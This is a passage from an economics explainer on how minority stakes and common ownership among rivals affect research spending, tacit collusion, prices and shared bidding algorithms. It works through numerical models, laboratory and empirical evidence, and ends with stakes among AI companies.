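The gap between the two kinds of competition also appears when the models use real ownership data. Vives reports that Dietzenbacher and colleagues used shareholdings in the Dutch financial sector to calculate that the stakes raised margins by up to 8% if firms competed on quantity and by up to 2% if they competed on price. Both figures are model predictions based on the same stakes, so they don't show which model fits the sector.

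### What happens to research

Besides price and output, rivals choose how much to spend on research, and stakes can raise or lower that spending.

López and Vives study firms that each choose output and research at the same time. Research lowers a firm's own unit cost. A fraction β of the benefit, called the spillover, also reaches each rival, because engineers change jobs and rivals can take products apart.

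In the two-firm Cournot market without stakes, each firm makes 30 units, so lowering its unit cost by 1 is worth 30. With λ = 0.25 each firm makes only 27.7 units, but it also counts a quarter of what its research saves its rival. If a share β of the cost cut spills over to the rival, the cut is worth 27.7 × (1 + 0.25 × β), which is 27.7 if nothing spills over, exactly 30 if β is one third, and 31.2 if β is one half. Stakes therefore discourage research when less than a third of it spills over and encourage it when more does. López and Vives show that the threshold for linear demand is 1 ÷ (1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of firms, so it falls as more firms compete.

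Real spillovers may often exceed that threshold. Vives cites Bloom and co-authors (2013), who estimated an average between 0.4 and 0.5, but López and Vives note that the estimates vary a lot between industries.

More research doesn't necessarily help customers, because the firms may keep the savings. Customers gain only if output rises. Suppose that lowering unit cost by *x* requires spending *k* × *x*² ÷ 2 on research. With two firms and a price that falls by 1 for each unit sold, output rises with λ only if β × (1 + β) is greater than *k*, so research has to be cheap as well as hard to keep secret. In the numerical market, unit cost is only 10, and any *k* low enough to meet this condition would make the firms want to cut it by more than 10. Stakes there therefore raise the price however much research spills over.

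Customers are most likely to benefit from the stakes when the firms barely compete. Vives points out that if products are independent and knowledge spills over, full internalisation is best for customers. The stakes then have no competition to soften and only make each firm care whether its research helps the other.

López and Vives treat research as a reliable way to cut costs. In Shelegia and Spiegel's *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation* (2024), research can fail, and its benefits don't spill over to the rival. Two firms with identical products decide how much to invest, see whose research succeeded, and then set prices.

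Suppose both firms start with a unit cost of 10 and successful research cuts it to 0. Without stakes, a firm that succeeds alone charges 10, sells 90 units and earns 900. If both succeed or both fail, competition drives their profits to zero. Now let each own 25% of the other. By the ceiling formula, a firm that succeeds alone can charge up to 13.33 and earn up to about 1,156. Succeeding alone is worth more, which encourages research. Shelegia and Spiegel call this the price effect.

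They also identify a cannibalisation effect. If only the rival succeeds, the firm now values its share of the rival's profit at a quarter of 1,156, or 289, and it would wipe that out by succeeding too. If the innovator charges the most it can, the cannibalisation effect is larger than the price effect only when the rival's chance of success is above about 47%.

In this example, customers pay 13.33 if only one firm succeeds and 10 if both fail, because the stake protects a lone winner from being undercut. Customers gain only when both succeed, but over some range more research makes both a lone success and a joint success more likely. Shelegia and Spiegel therefore find no simple rule for how stakes affect customers. While stakes are small, raising the larger of two unequal stakes always harms customers in their model with unit demand (each customer buys one unit or none). Raising the smaller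 one helps if research is cheap enough, but raising two equal stakes together always harms them.

When equal stakes are large enough for a lone innovator to charge the full monopoly price, they lead to more research than a research-sharing joint venture, and sometimes more than a full merger. Customers also do better than under a merger, though they might still prefer no stakes at all.

The effect of stakes also depends on the kind of research. Shelegia and Spiegel describe a model by Stenbacka and Van Moer (2023) in which firms try to invent new products. Stakes can raise welfare there even without spillovers, because softer competition makes a successful product more profitable. By contrast, a cheaper production process is worth less to firms with stakes, because they make fewer units.

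A stake can also create the spillover. In Ghosh and Morita (2017), which Shelegia and Spiegel also discuss, a firm with a better production method shares it with a rival only if it owns enough of that rival to gain more from the rival's lower costs than it loses in competition. Sharing the method can raise total surplus, and sometimes customers gain too.

Most evidence on innovation comes from common ownership, where any effect also depends on managers acting on their shareholders' other holdings. Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, study US listed companies and find the pattern that the spillover models predict. More common ownership goes with fewer heavily cited patents where firms sell close substitutes, and with more where their technologies spill over strongly. Only some of these results persist when they use just the ownership changes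 caused by BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager. That is the better test, because the purchase changed who owned many companies for reasons that had little to do with their research. Lewellen and Lowry (2021), cited by Shelegia and Spiegel, found no significant effect on research spending or profits from mergers between financial institutions more broadly, even though these mergers raised common ownership substantially for years.

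## Do stakes make lasting cooperation easier or harder?

Rivals can cooperate more when they meet repeatedly, because each can later punish the other for cheating. A stake in the other makes cheating less tempting, but it can also make the punishment milder. When firms compete on price with identical products, only the first effect operates, and stakes help cooperation a lot. When firms choose quantities, the two effects nearly cancel.

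### Cheating now and paying later

Tacit collusion is cooperation that firms keep up without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cheats. In the standard model, two firms cooperate until one cheats, then compete normally in every later round.

Let *G* be what a firm gains by cheating once, and let *L* be what it loses in each later round because cooperation has ended. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next round, so an impatient firm, or one that may soon leave the market, has a low δ. The later losses add up to *L* × δ ÷ (1 − δ), and cheating doesn't pay as long as they are at least *G*. The lowest δ that meets this condition is the critical discount factor:

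δ\* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

In the earlier quantity market, two firms without stakes earn 1,012.50 each if they cooperate by producing 22.5 units each, and 900 each if they compete. A firm that cheats while the other cooperates earns about 1,139. So *G* is 126.6, *L* is 112.5 and δ\* is 0.529. The firms will therefore cooperate if they value the next round at 60% of the present one, but not if they value it at 50%.

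A lower δ\* means that less patient firms can sustain cooperation, but they may still fail to do so, so economists also run laboratory tests of repeated play.

### Price competition with identical products

Suppose two firms share the monopoly profit of 2,025 and each puts weight λ on the other's profit. Cooperation is worth 1,012.50 × (1 + λ) to each firm per round. A firm that shaves its price takes the whole 2,025 once. After that, both charge cost and earn nothing, with or without stakes. Therefore

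δ\* = (2,025 − 1,012.50 × (1 + λ)) ÷ 2,025 = (1 − λ) ÷ 2

Without stakes, δ\* is 0.5. It falls to 0.375 with λ = 0.25 and to 0.25 with λ = 0.5. These stakes had no effect when the firms met only once, but when the firms meet repeatedly, they allow much less patient firms to charge the monopoly price.

Rodriguez compares buying a stake to tying one's own hands. A firm may not want a price war but fear that its rival will start one first. Once it owns part of the rival, it would lose money by cutting its price, so its promise not to cut is easier to believe.

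### Choosing quantities

With the same stakes under Cournot competition, the calculation has three parts. Cooperation is again worth 1,012.50 × (1 + λ) per round. If the rival sticks to 22.5 units, the best way to cheat is to make 11.25 × (3 − λ) units, which is worth 126.56 × (3 + λ)². Normal competition is worth 8,100 × (1 + λ)² ÷ (3 + λ)². Subtracting gives

*G* = 126.56 × (1 − λ)²

*L* = 1,012.50 × (1 + λ) × (1 − λ)² ÷ (3 + λ)²

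The factor (1 − λ)² appears in both, so it drops out of the ratio:

δ\* = (3 + λ)² ÷ (17 + 14λ + λ²)

At λ = 0.25, the gain from cheating falls by 44%, from 126.6 to 71.2, but the loss from punishment also falls by 40%, from 112.5 to 67.4. Punishment is weaker because stakes make the firms compete less hard even without cooperation. As a result, the critical discount factor falls only from 0.529 to 0.514, and it stays at or above 0.5 for every λ below 1. At λ = 1, there is nothing to gain by cheating.

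### When the demand curve bends

The two effects are so closely balanced in the quantity market that a different demand curve can change which one is larger. Malueg's *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals* (1990; journal version 1992) showed that stakes can make collusion harder. *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion* (de Haas and Paha, 2020) reports that this result holds for convex demand, where the price falls steeply at first and then more slowly as output grows. *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* (Pal and Petrakis) reports Malueg's finding that equal stakes always make collusion easier when demand is linear or concave.

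Malueg used the demand curve price = (1 − total output)ˣ, which is a straight line at *x* = 1 and becomes more convex as *x* grows. With *x* = 3 and no production costs, δ\* is 0.488 without stakes, 0.482 at λ = 0.25 and 0.491 at λ = 0.75, so small stakes make lasting cooperation slightly easier and large ones make it slightly harder. On a still more convex curve, where each extra unit lowers the price by the same percentage, even small stakes raise δ\*, from 0.446 without stakes to 0.450 at λ = 0.25 and 0.463 at λ = 0.5.

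These changes are all small. Malueg's result mainly shows that stakes don't always help firms collude. It isn't evidence that regulators could break up a cartel by encouraging its members to buy equal stakes in each other.

### Why one firm without stakes can matter

In Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel's model (*Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, 2006), an increase in one firm's stake in another never hinders collusion. They assume price competition, identical products and equal costs, so punishment drives profits to zero whatever stakes the firms hold.

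They study any number of firms with any pattern of holdings. With *n* firms, each firm's own critical discount factor works out as

1 − (1 + the sum of its weights on its rivals) ÷ *n*

Collusion among all the firms requires every firm to be patient enough, so the highest of these numbers is the threshold for the whole group. Gilo and colleagues call the firm with the highest number the industry maverick. If three firms each own 20% of each of the other two, every weight is 0.25 and δ\* is 0.5, compared with 0.667 without stakes. If the third firm then sells its holdings, its own number returns to 0.667, and the other firms' stakes no longer make collusion easier.

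An increase in firm *r*'s stake in firm *s* therefore helps collusion only if every maverick owns part of *r*, directly or through other firms, and *s* isn't a maverick itself. The second condition is needed because buying part of a firm changes the buyer's incentives but not the target's. US merger guidelines treated buying a maverick as especially dangerous, but that concern applies to a buyer who gains control and can change how the maverick behaves.

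A transfer of shares between rivals can make collusion harder. In the three-firm example, suppose firm 1 buys firm 2's 20% stake in firm 3. The rivals' total holdings in each other stay the same, but firm 2 now has a smaller stake in its rivals' profits, and δ\* rises from 0.5 to 0.565. Gilo and colleagues mention a similar trade in the steel industry. Arcelor bought part of Acesita's holding in CST, a Brazilian rival of both, raising its stake in CST from 18.6% to 27.95%.

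Adding firms normally makes collusion harder, but stakes can reverse this too. If every firm owns 10% of every other, δ\* is 0.656 with four firms, 0.686 with five and 0.694 with six, then falls to 0.686 with seven. With more firms, each gets a larger part of its income from its rivals.

The person who controls a firm may also personally hold shares in a rival. If she owns all of her firm and 25% of its only rival, δ\* for her is 0.375. If she sells half of her own firm but keeps control, her weight on the rival doubles to 0.5 and δ\* falls to 0.25. Gilo and colleagues give the example of Ford, which controlled the car rental company Hertz and cut its holding from 55% to 49% shortly after buying a passive stake in Hertz's rival Budget. They suggest, based on their model rather than evidence on rental prices, that this may have promoted collusion.

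Gilo and colleagues set aside Malueg's result, arguing that the deterrent effect probably dominates in practice because otherwise firms would have no reason to invest in rivals. This argument is unconvincing because mutual stakes raise both firms' profits in the quantity market even if the firms never collude, so firms could want stakes without expecting any help with collusion.

### When only one firm holds a stake

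De Haas and Paha put the earlier models into one framework with two firms and three kinds of competition. They also study how firm 2's stake in firm 1 affects firm 1's willingness to cooperate, which earlier work had mostly neglected. The stake makes firm 2 compete less aggressively, so firm 1 loses less if cooperation breaks down. Firm 1's gain from cheating stays the same because it owns nothing in firm 2.

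A one-way stake affects cooperation much more than equal stakes do. Suppose firm 2 owns 25% of firm 1 in the quantity market, and firm 1 owns none of firm 2. When they compete, firm 1 makes 32.7 units, firm 2 makes 24.5, and firm 1 has an operating profit of 1,071. Firm 1 would earn only 1,012.50 by cooperating on equal terms, so it would not cooperate on those terms however patient it was. Even a one-way stake of 10% raises firm 1's critical discount factor from 0.529 to 0.719.

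The same calculation for other kinds of competition gives:

| How the firms compete | δ\* without stakes | δ\* if both own 25% | δ\* for the firm without a stake if only its rival owns 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, identical products | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Prices, differing products (*d* = 0.5) | 0.529 | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Quantities, straight-line demand | 0.529 | 0.514 | cooperation fails at any δ |
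| Quantities, price falls by a fixed percentage per unit | 0.446 | 0.450 | 0.794 |

De Haas and Paha argue that stakes are more likely to destabilise collusion when firms set prices for differing products than when they set quantities. When a firm buys a stake in its rival, it raises its price and the rival follows, so both may earn more after collusion breaks down. But in the market used here, equal stakes make collusion easier to sustain, because they cut the gain from cheating by 44% and the loss from punishment by only 16%.

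Cooperation fails in the third row partly because the firms split output equally. Pal and Petrakis let them divide the profit differently. If the split keeps the two sets of owners' incomes in the same ratio as under competition, firm 1 produces 25.7 of the 45 units and firm 2 produces 19.3. With this split, δ\* is 0.519 for both firms, slightly lower than without stakes, and a larger stake on either side makes cooperation easier.

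If the firms' bargaining power is fixed in advance, raising both of two very unequal stakes can still make cooperation harder. But in Pal and Petrakis's example, raising the stakes from 10% and 42% to 11% and 43% only increases δ\* from 0.51342 to 0.51346. How the gains are divided matters more than the average size of the stakes.

### When one firm has lower costs

Firms with identical products may have different costs. *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion under cost asymmetries* (Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev, 2013) returns to price competition and assumes that firms charge the same price, split the market equally and can't pay each other directly. If nobody holds stakes, the firm with the lowest costs is the maverick, because it can undercut the others and still make a profit after collusion breaks down.

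Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 10 and firm 2 has a unit cost of 20. If they share the market at a price of 55, firm 1 earns 1,012.50 per round. If it cheated, it would earn 2,025 in that round and then 800 in each later round by charging just under 20. Its δ\* is therefore (2,025 − 1,012.50) ÷ (2,025 − 800), or 0.827, while firm 2's is 0.5.

If firm 1 buys 25% of firm 2, it loses its share of firm 2's profit when it cheats. It also now prefers a price of 56, because firm 2 has higher costs and does better at a higher price. Its income from cooperating rises to 1,210 and its δ\* falls to 0.665. A one-way stake therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain when the low-cost firm buys it, and it also raises the collusive price. A stake held only by firm 2 would have no effect in this model, since firm 2 is already the more willing to cooperate.

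Gilo, Spiegel and Temurshoev extend their result to firms that all hold stakes and again find that a larger stake never hinders collusion, although a transfer between rivals can. But they assume that once collusion breaks down, the lowest-cost firm charges just under the second-lowest cost. Shelegia and Spiegel showed that the lowest-cost firm may be able to charge more if the costlier firm owns part of it. In the example, if firm 2 owned 25% of firm 1, the price after a breakdown could be as high as 23.33. Firm 1 would then earn about 1,022 per round, more than it gets from sharing the market at 55, and would have no reason to collude. So even under price competition, the claim that stakes never hinder collusion depends on how firms behave after cooperation ends.

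### Fines

De Haas and Paha add a competition authority that may detect collusion in any round and fine both firms. An expected fine of 10 per round (say a 1% chance of a fine of 1,000) makes cooperation less valuable, and with a stake each firm also bears part of the other's fine. In the quantity market with straight-line demand, the fine raises δ\* from 0.529 to 0.553 without stakes and from 0.514 to 0.565 with λ = 0.25. Stakes therefore make collusion harder when there is a fine, although they make it easier without one.

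The fine has this effect because firms with stakes gain less from colluding. At λ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 67.4 more per round than normal competition, compared with 112.5 without stakes, so the same fine takes away a larger share of the benefit. An expected fine of about 6 per round, less than 1% of what each firm earns by colluding, is enough to cancel the small advantage these stakes gave.

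De Haas and Paha also claim that a fine can make stakes destabilise collusion when firms compete on price with identical products. In this market, their formula gives that result only if the expected fine is above 1,012.50 per round. That is more than each firm earns by colluding, so neither would want to collude.

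## Do real firms and people in experiments behave as the theory says?

People in laboratory markets compete less when they share in each other's earnings, even in a market where Nash equilibrium predicts no difference. Studies of real firms that own part of a rival mostly also find weaker competition, though the price increases look small. Economists still disagree about whether common ownership affects prices.

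### Stakes in the laboratory

A firm may buy into a rival because it already expects prices to rise, so it is hard to tell whether the stake itself had any effect. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by assigning the stakes. In an experiment by Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021), pairs of participants ran two firms that sold the same product and had no costs. Each participant chose a price from 0 to 100. The cheaper firm sold one unit to each of 100 simulated customers, and firms with equal prices split the customers.

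Participants without stakes received everything their own firm earned. Those with stakes received 90%, 75% or 60% of their own firm's earnings, plus 10%, 25% or 40% of the other firm's. These passive stakes gave them profit weights of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.67.

In one version, 144 participants kept the same partner for a series of rounds. In the other, 96 participants met a randomly chosen partner in each round, so they couldn't expect to punish or reward anyone later. After each round, there was a 90% chance of another.

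The theory doesn't clearly predict that stakes will matter in either version. With changing partners, both firms should charge 0 at every weight below 1. With fixed partners, the discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price of 100 falls from 0.5 without stakes to 0.17 at a weight of 0.67. But a 90% chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.9, which is high enough even without stakes.

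Prices rose with stakes in both versions. The averages below use the lower of the two prices, which is what customers paid.

| Profit weight λ | Average price, changing partners | Average price, fixed partners | Fixed-partner markets where both charged 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 37.8 | 6% |
| 0.11 | 34.7 | 53.0 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 57.7 | 81.9 | 61% |

Participants with fixed partners often cooperated fully when the stakes were large. At a weight of 0.33, though, few pairs settled on 100, and the average price was the same as with changing partners. Benndorf and Odenkirchen had only six independent groups at each weight, so a few uncooperative pairs could account for much of the difference.

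The prices with changing partners are more surprising because cooperation explains almost none of them. At every weight, both firms charged 100 in at most 2% of these markets. Benndorf and Odenkirchen explain the increase with quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which people make mistakes, but make a mistake less often the more it reduces their payoff.

Suppose the other firm charges 50. Without stakes, a participant who matches that price earns 2,500, and one who undercuts it by 1 earns 4,900. With a weight of 0.67, matching still earns 2,500, but undercutting earns only 60% of 4,900, or 2,940. Undercutting is still better, so the Nash prediction doesn't change, but the gain from it falls from 2,400 to 440. Being undercut also does less harm, since a participant who charges 60 against the other's 50 earns nothing without stakes and 2,000 with them. People who don't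 always find the best price will therefore choose high prices more often.

This explanation fits the data well, but Benndorf and Odenkirchen fitted the amount of error separately for each weight, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. In the fitted model, participants without stakes are about three times as sensitive to differences in profit as those with a weight of 0.11. The model therefore attributes part of the jump from 19.6 to 34.7 to noisier play, but it doesn't explain why a small stake would make play noisier. This version also had only two independent groups at each weight.

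Even with no stakes in each other, participants with changing partners charged well above the predicted price of 0. The earlier result that two agents who swap 40% of their earnings still compete away all their profit assumes that both pursue even the smallest advantage, which these participants didn't do.

Stakes also raised prices in an experiment where they should under the standard theory. In *Anti-competitive effects of partial cross-ownership*, Hariskos, Königstein and Papadopoulos (2022) had pairs of firms choose quantities and raised their mutual passive stakes from 10% to 40%. In the market where price is 100 minus total output, this change should raise the price from 41.9 to 47.1 under the theory. Hariskos and colleagues found an increase they considered large enough to concern competition authorities.

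### Firms that buy into their rivals

Outside the laboratory, the most direct evidence on prices comes from Nain and Wang (2018), who studied 774 purchases of minority stakes in rivals by US manufacturers between 1980 and 2010. *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions* (Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that they found these purchases raised prices by 2% and margins by 0.7%. In a summary posted by the law professor Sokol, Nain and Wang add that the increases were greater when the buyer took a larger stake and when the two firms had larger market shares.

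The theory predicts this pattern, but the firms chose when to buy, and they may buy more of a rival's shares when they expect competition to weaken. Nain and Wang controlled for other influences on prices, but they couldn't assign stakes at random, as experimenters can in a laboratory.

A stake's voting rights may matter more than its right to income. Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos (2014) estimated a model of the wet-shaving market, where Gillette had bought a 22.9% non-voting stake in its rival Wilkinson Sword in 1990. Heim and colleagues report that, according to the model, this purchase had a negligible effect on prices. A voting stake of the same size, with which Gillette could also have influenced what Wilkinson Sword charged, would have raised the price of Wilkinson Sword's blades by 2.1% to 2.7%.

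Heim and colleagues took a less direct approach and studied when firms buy stakes in rivals. They used the introduction of leniency programmes, which let a cartel member avoid fines and criminal sanctions by reporting the cartel and cooperating with the authorities. These programmes make cartels less stable because each member must worry that another will confess first.

A stake can reduce that worry. Suppose two firms collude, and if one confesses, the other is fined 1,000. A firm that owns 20% of the other would lose 200 through its stake by confessing. The other firm knows this and has less reason to rush to the authorities. If the cartel collapses anyway, the stake may still weaken the competition that follows.

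Heim and colleagues collected data on 63 countries, 54 of which introduced a leniency programme between 1990 and 2013. Purchases of minority stakes in domestic rivals rose sharply within a year or two of the programme's start and then fell back. Purchases of stakes in foreign firms and in firms outside the buyer's industry didn't rise. The increase appeared only in countries with effective antitrust enforcement, criminal penalties for cartels and little corruption, where a leniency programme is a real threat to cartels. Most of the extra purchases were of stakes between 10% and 25% in large firms. Stakes of this size are significant but usually too small to require a merger notification.

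I think these results are good evidence that colluding firms regard stakes in rivals as useful, because a general boom in share purchases would be unlikely to produce this combination. They are weaker evidence that the stakes have the effect the firms want. Heim and colleagues measured purchases rather than prices, and they can't tell whether the buyers wanted to save their cartels or to soften the effects of the collapse. Some of the stakes may also have brought influence or information as well as income.

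The history of cartels raises the same difficulty. In the 1920s the explosives makers du Pont and Nobel bought stakes in DAG, a German competitor that had been taking business from them. Nobel's chairman wrote that the investment secured "a closer and more binding community of interests" than any other practicable form of cooperation. But DAG also agreed to stay out of the British markets for five years, which would have reduced competition even without the stakes. In 2014 Brazil's competition authority fined a cement cartel and ordered its members to sell their stakes in each other. It found that they had used the stakes to exchange sensitive information as well as to share profits.

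### How much cross-ownership adds among car makers

Car makers have long held shares in one another. For years Renault owned about 43% of Nissan, and Nissan owned 15% of Renault. Car makers also have shareholders in common, so both kinds of ownership could affect how hard they compete.

*Common-Ownership Versus Cross-Ownership* (Huse, Ribeiro and Verboven, 2024) compares the two kinds of ownership link in the global car industry from 2007 to 2021. Common-ownership links made up 31% to 39% of the manufacturers' equity, and cross-ownership links only 6% to 9%. Yet counting the cross-ownership links raised the average weight on competitors' profits by 33% to 68%.

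Salop and O'Brien's formula shows why a small amount of cross-ownership can have such a large effect. In the earlier example, a fund owns 10% of each of two firms, each firm's founder owns 50%, and each firm's weight on the other is only about 0.04. If firm 1 buys 10% of firm 2 from the tiny shareholders who own the rest, its weight on firm 2 rises to about 0.14. The fund's stake in firm 2 affects firm 1's choices only as far as the fund influences firm 1, but firm 1's own stake pays all of firm 1's shareholders, including the founder.

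In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Huse and colleagues explain that cross-ownership raises the weights that common owners already create, and also creates weights between firms that have no common owners. How much cross-ownership adds depends on the details of the calculation. An earlier draft by Huse, Ribeiro and Verboven concluded that ignoring cross-ownership understates the average weight by 41% to 105%.

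These weights don't show whether cars cost more as a result.

Even a large weight may have little effect on an industry's total output. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* simulates the sale of Chinese stakes in overseas lithium producers to local owners and finds that lithium output rises by only 0.06%. Producers that extract lithium from brine expand because they no longer protect the profits of affiliated refineries, but refineries that lose their stakes in mines cut back because they no longer share in the mines' profits on the ore they buy. The simulation takes the formula's weights as given, so it can't test whether owners behave as the theory says.

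### The dispute over airline fares

Investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in several competing US airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) compared changes in ticket prices on individual routes with changes in the modified concentration index (MHHI). Fares rose on routes where common ownership increased. They estimated that fares on the average route were roughly 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

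Critics object that the index can change when nobody has bought or sold any airline stock, because its common-ownership term multiplies the profit weights by the airlines' market shares. Suppose two airlines each put a weight of 0.25 on the other's profit. If they split a route equally, the term is 50 × 50 × (0.25 + 0.25), or 1,250. If one of them cuts its fares and gets 80% of the passengers, the term drops to 80 × 20 × (0.25 + 0.25), or 800. Fares and measured common ownership have fallen together, although the owners are the same and did not cause either fall.

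Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, re-examined the fares and concluded that the correlation came from the market shares in the index, not from ownership or control. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, replaced the index with measures of each airline's incentives to consider its rivals' profits. They found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

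Azar and colleagues have defended their result. The objection applies least to the part of their study that uses BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which Antón and colleagues also used to study innovation. The purchase had little to do with airlines, and common ownership and fares are still correlated when Azar and colleagues use only the ownership changes it caused. If researchers calculate each route's exposure from market shares before the purchase, later changes in those shares can't create the correlation.

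But a route's exposure to the purchase still depends on which airlines flew it and their market shares. The most exposed routes could differ from other routes in ways that affected later fares. The purchase also came in 2009, during a recession and close to the mergers of Delta with Northwest and United with Continental. The dispute is therefore about whether fares on the most exposed routes would have changed in the same way as other fares if BlackRock had never made the purchase, which no regression can check directly.

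I treat the airline estimate as suggestive and have little confidence in its size. Studies of other industries don't settle the matter either. Heim and colleagues report that Azar, Raina and Schmalz (2021) also found higher bank fees where the same institutions own competing banks, but Shelegia and Spiegel cite Lewellen and Lowry's finding of no significant effect on profits.

### Testing for a profit weight in breakfast cereal

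Another approach avoids the concentration index and estimates the profit weight that best explains the prices firms charge. Prices alone aren't enough to estimate this weight, because a high price can reflect either a weight on rivals' profits or a high cost.

If the two firms from earlier, which set prices for partly similar products (*d* = 0.5), charge 42.7, they might have a unit cost of 10 and a profit weight of 0.25, or they might have a unit cost of 14.1 and ignore each other's profits. To tell which is true, economists estimate demand and calculate the costs that each possible weight implies. They then look for something that changes the firms' margins but shouldn't change their costs, such as the arrival of a competing product. If the costs implied by one weight change whenever such a product arrives, that weight is probably wrong.

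Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) applied a test of this kind to US breakfast cereal in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*. The large cereal makers have many investors in common, so the formula gives them substantial weights on each other's profits. Backus and colleagues found no effect of common ownership on prices. The test depends on accurate demand estimates and on finding a variable that really doesn't affect costs. I find it more convincing than the airline regressions because it doesn't mix the effects of ownership with those of market shares, as the index can. However, it covers only one industry.

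### How investors could influence managers

Common owners can influence managers through shareholder votes, as in the election models described earlier, and may also do so through pay. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, propose that investors who own several rivals reward managers less for good performance.

A manager with strong performance pay works hard to cut costs, which lets the firm win customers from its rivals. An investor who owns all of the rivals gains much less from this than one who owns only that firm, because part of the profit comes from other firms in the same portfolio. The common owner therefore has less reason to pay for the effort. Firms with common owners then have higher costs and charge higher prices, even if their managers never think about rivals' profits. Antón and colleagues found that top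 managers' wealth depends less on their firm's performance where common ownership is higher, both when comparing firms over time and when studying a change in ownership.

The evidence supports the link from ownership to pay but doesn't establish how much prices rise as a result. It also suggests that common ownership could raise prices without making firms behave as though they were maximising joint profit. In the Cournot market from earlier, suppose that weaker pay incentives let both firms' unit costs rise from 10 to 20. The price rises from 40 to 46.7, the same as if costs had stayed at 10 and each firm had put a weight of 0.375 on the other's profit. But each firm's profit falls from 900 to 711, whereas with that weight it would have risen to 978.

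### Batteries that share bidding software

Firms may also protect a rival's profit without any ownership link. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, estimates that separately owned Australian grid batteries can bid as if they put a weight close to 1 on each other's profit when the same company's software places their bids.

Grid batteries store electricity when it is cheap, often around midday when solar output is high, and sell it in the evening. In Australia's main wholesale market, an auction sets a new price in each region every five minutes. A battery can offer energy at up to ten different prices, and the last offer needed to meet demand sets the price for everyone. Working out the best bids is complicated, so most owners leave it to software. Of the 52 batteries in Eschenbaum's data, which cover April 2025 to February 2026, 42 have a known software provider.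 Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run about two thirds of those batteries' capacity.

Batteries with the same provider tend to change their bids at the same times. After the market operator began publishing more information about how much energy the batteries held in July 2025, the average correlation in the timing of new bids rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for batteries with the same provider in the same region. For batteries in the same region with different providers, it stayed around 0.04. This doesn't show that the software protects rivals' profits, because two batteries that use the same forecasts and methods will make similar bids even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately.

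Eschenbaum therefore looked for profits that the software passed up. The test takes energy that a battery had offered just above the market price, reprices part of it at the market price, and calculates the result with a copy of the auction. The battery would have sold more, but the price would have fallen for every other battery. The calculation also includes the value of keeping the energy for later, so that a sensible decision to wait isn't counted as a missed profit.

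Suppose a battery's owner would have earned $100 more from a change to its bids, and batteries with the same provider but different owners would have lost $150. Software that maximized only the owner's profit would have made the change. Software that didn't make it acted as if it put a weight of at least 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67, on the other batteries' profits. Eschenbaum examined about 49,500 hypothetical changes of this kind to the evening bids of 19 batteries and calculated which weight left the fewest profitable opportunities unexplained.

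For both products, the estimate was at or close to 1 when the provider ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30%, Eschenbaum found no sign that the software considered other owners' profits, although the test had enough data to detect it. Above 70%, too few batteries had different owners for the test to work. The estimated cost to consumers is about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year. This is small for a national electricity market, but the battery fleet it is based on is growing quickly.

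Several checks support the result. Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups from nearby batteries with other providers, matched by number and capacity, and no group explained the bids as well as the batteries that shared software. The pattern was strongest in bids submitted less than 15 minutes before the auction, when forecasts are accurate, so forecast errors probably don't explain the missed profits. When Eschenbaum applied the test to batteries with the same owner, where the weight should be 1, the estimate was about 1.

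A hidden cost of selling energy is harder to rule out, at least for Fluence. Such a cost would make an owner hold back without any concern for rivals. For Tesla's software, the cost would have to be at least $16 per megawatt-hour, and in half of the cases no cost could explain the bids. For Fluence's, costs of $8 to $28 would be enough, and Eschenbaum's own estimates of the value of stored energy can vary by roughly $11, which is more than the low end of that range. The test also allowed only weights between 0 and 1, and most of the estimates are 1. The best-fitting weight might therefore be higher, which would suggest that the model leaves something out.

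The usual measures of ownership would miss this. Where the test found joint profit maximisation, 83% of the protected profit belonged to firms other than the one whose battery held back. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), whom Eschenbaum cites, found that a shared pricing algorithm also took competitors' profits into account when setting apartment rents. In both markets, the weight on a rival's profit seems to come from whoever makes the decision, not from a claim on the rival's income.

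Eschenbaum infers the weight from the bids and so can't tell where it comes from. Somebody may have designed the software to maximise profit across all of a provider's customers, or the behaviour may have emerged from how the software forecasts prices and plans bids. The behaviour may not last as long as it would with a stake. A stake gives its owner a continuing reason to protect the rival's profit, but a battery owner who switched to another provider would have no such reason, because the owner receives nothing from the other batteries.

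## Do stakes among AI companies soften their race, and how does the law treat them?

Several companies that sell AI models also own part of a competitor. Google and Amazon together hold about 28% of Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with theirs. In theory these stakes give Google and Amazon a reason to compete a little less hard, but they give Anthropic no reason to do the same. The stakes would probably have to be mutual and larger to slow a race noticeably. The most prominent recent US lawsuit over shareholdings in competitors concerns investors' influence over companies. Its first settlement does not address the incentive a company has to compete less hard against a rival it partly owns but does not influence.

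### Who owns what in late 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of its stock at the same price in a private sale.

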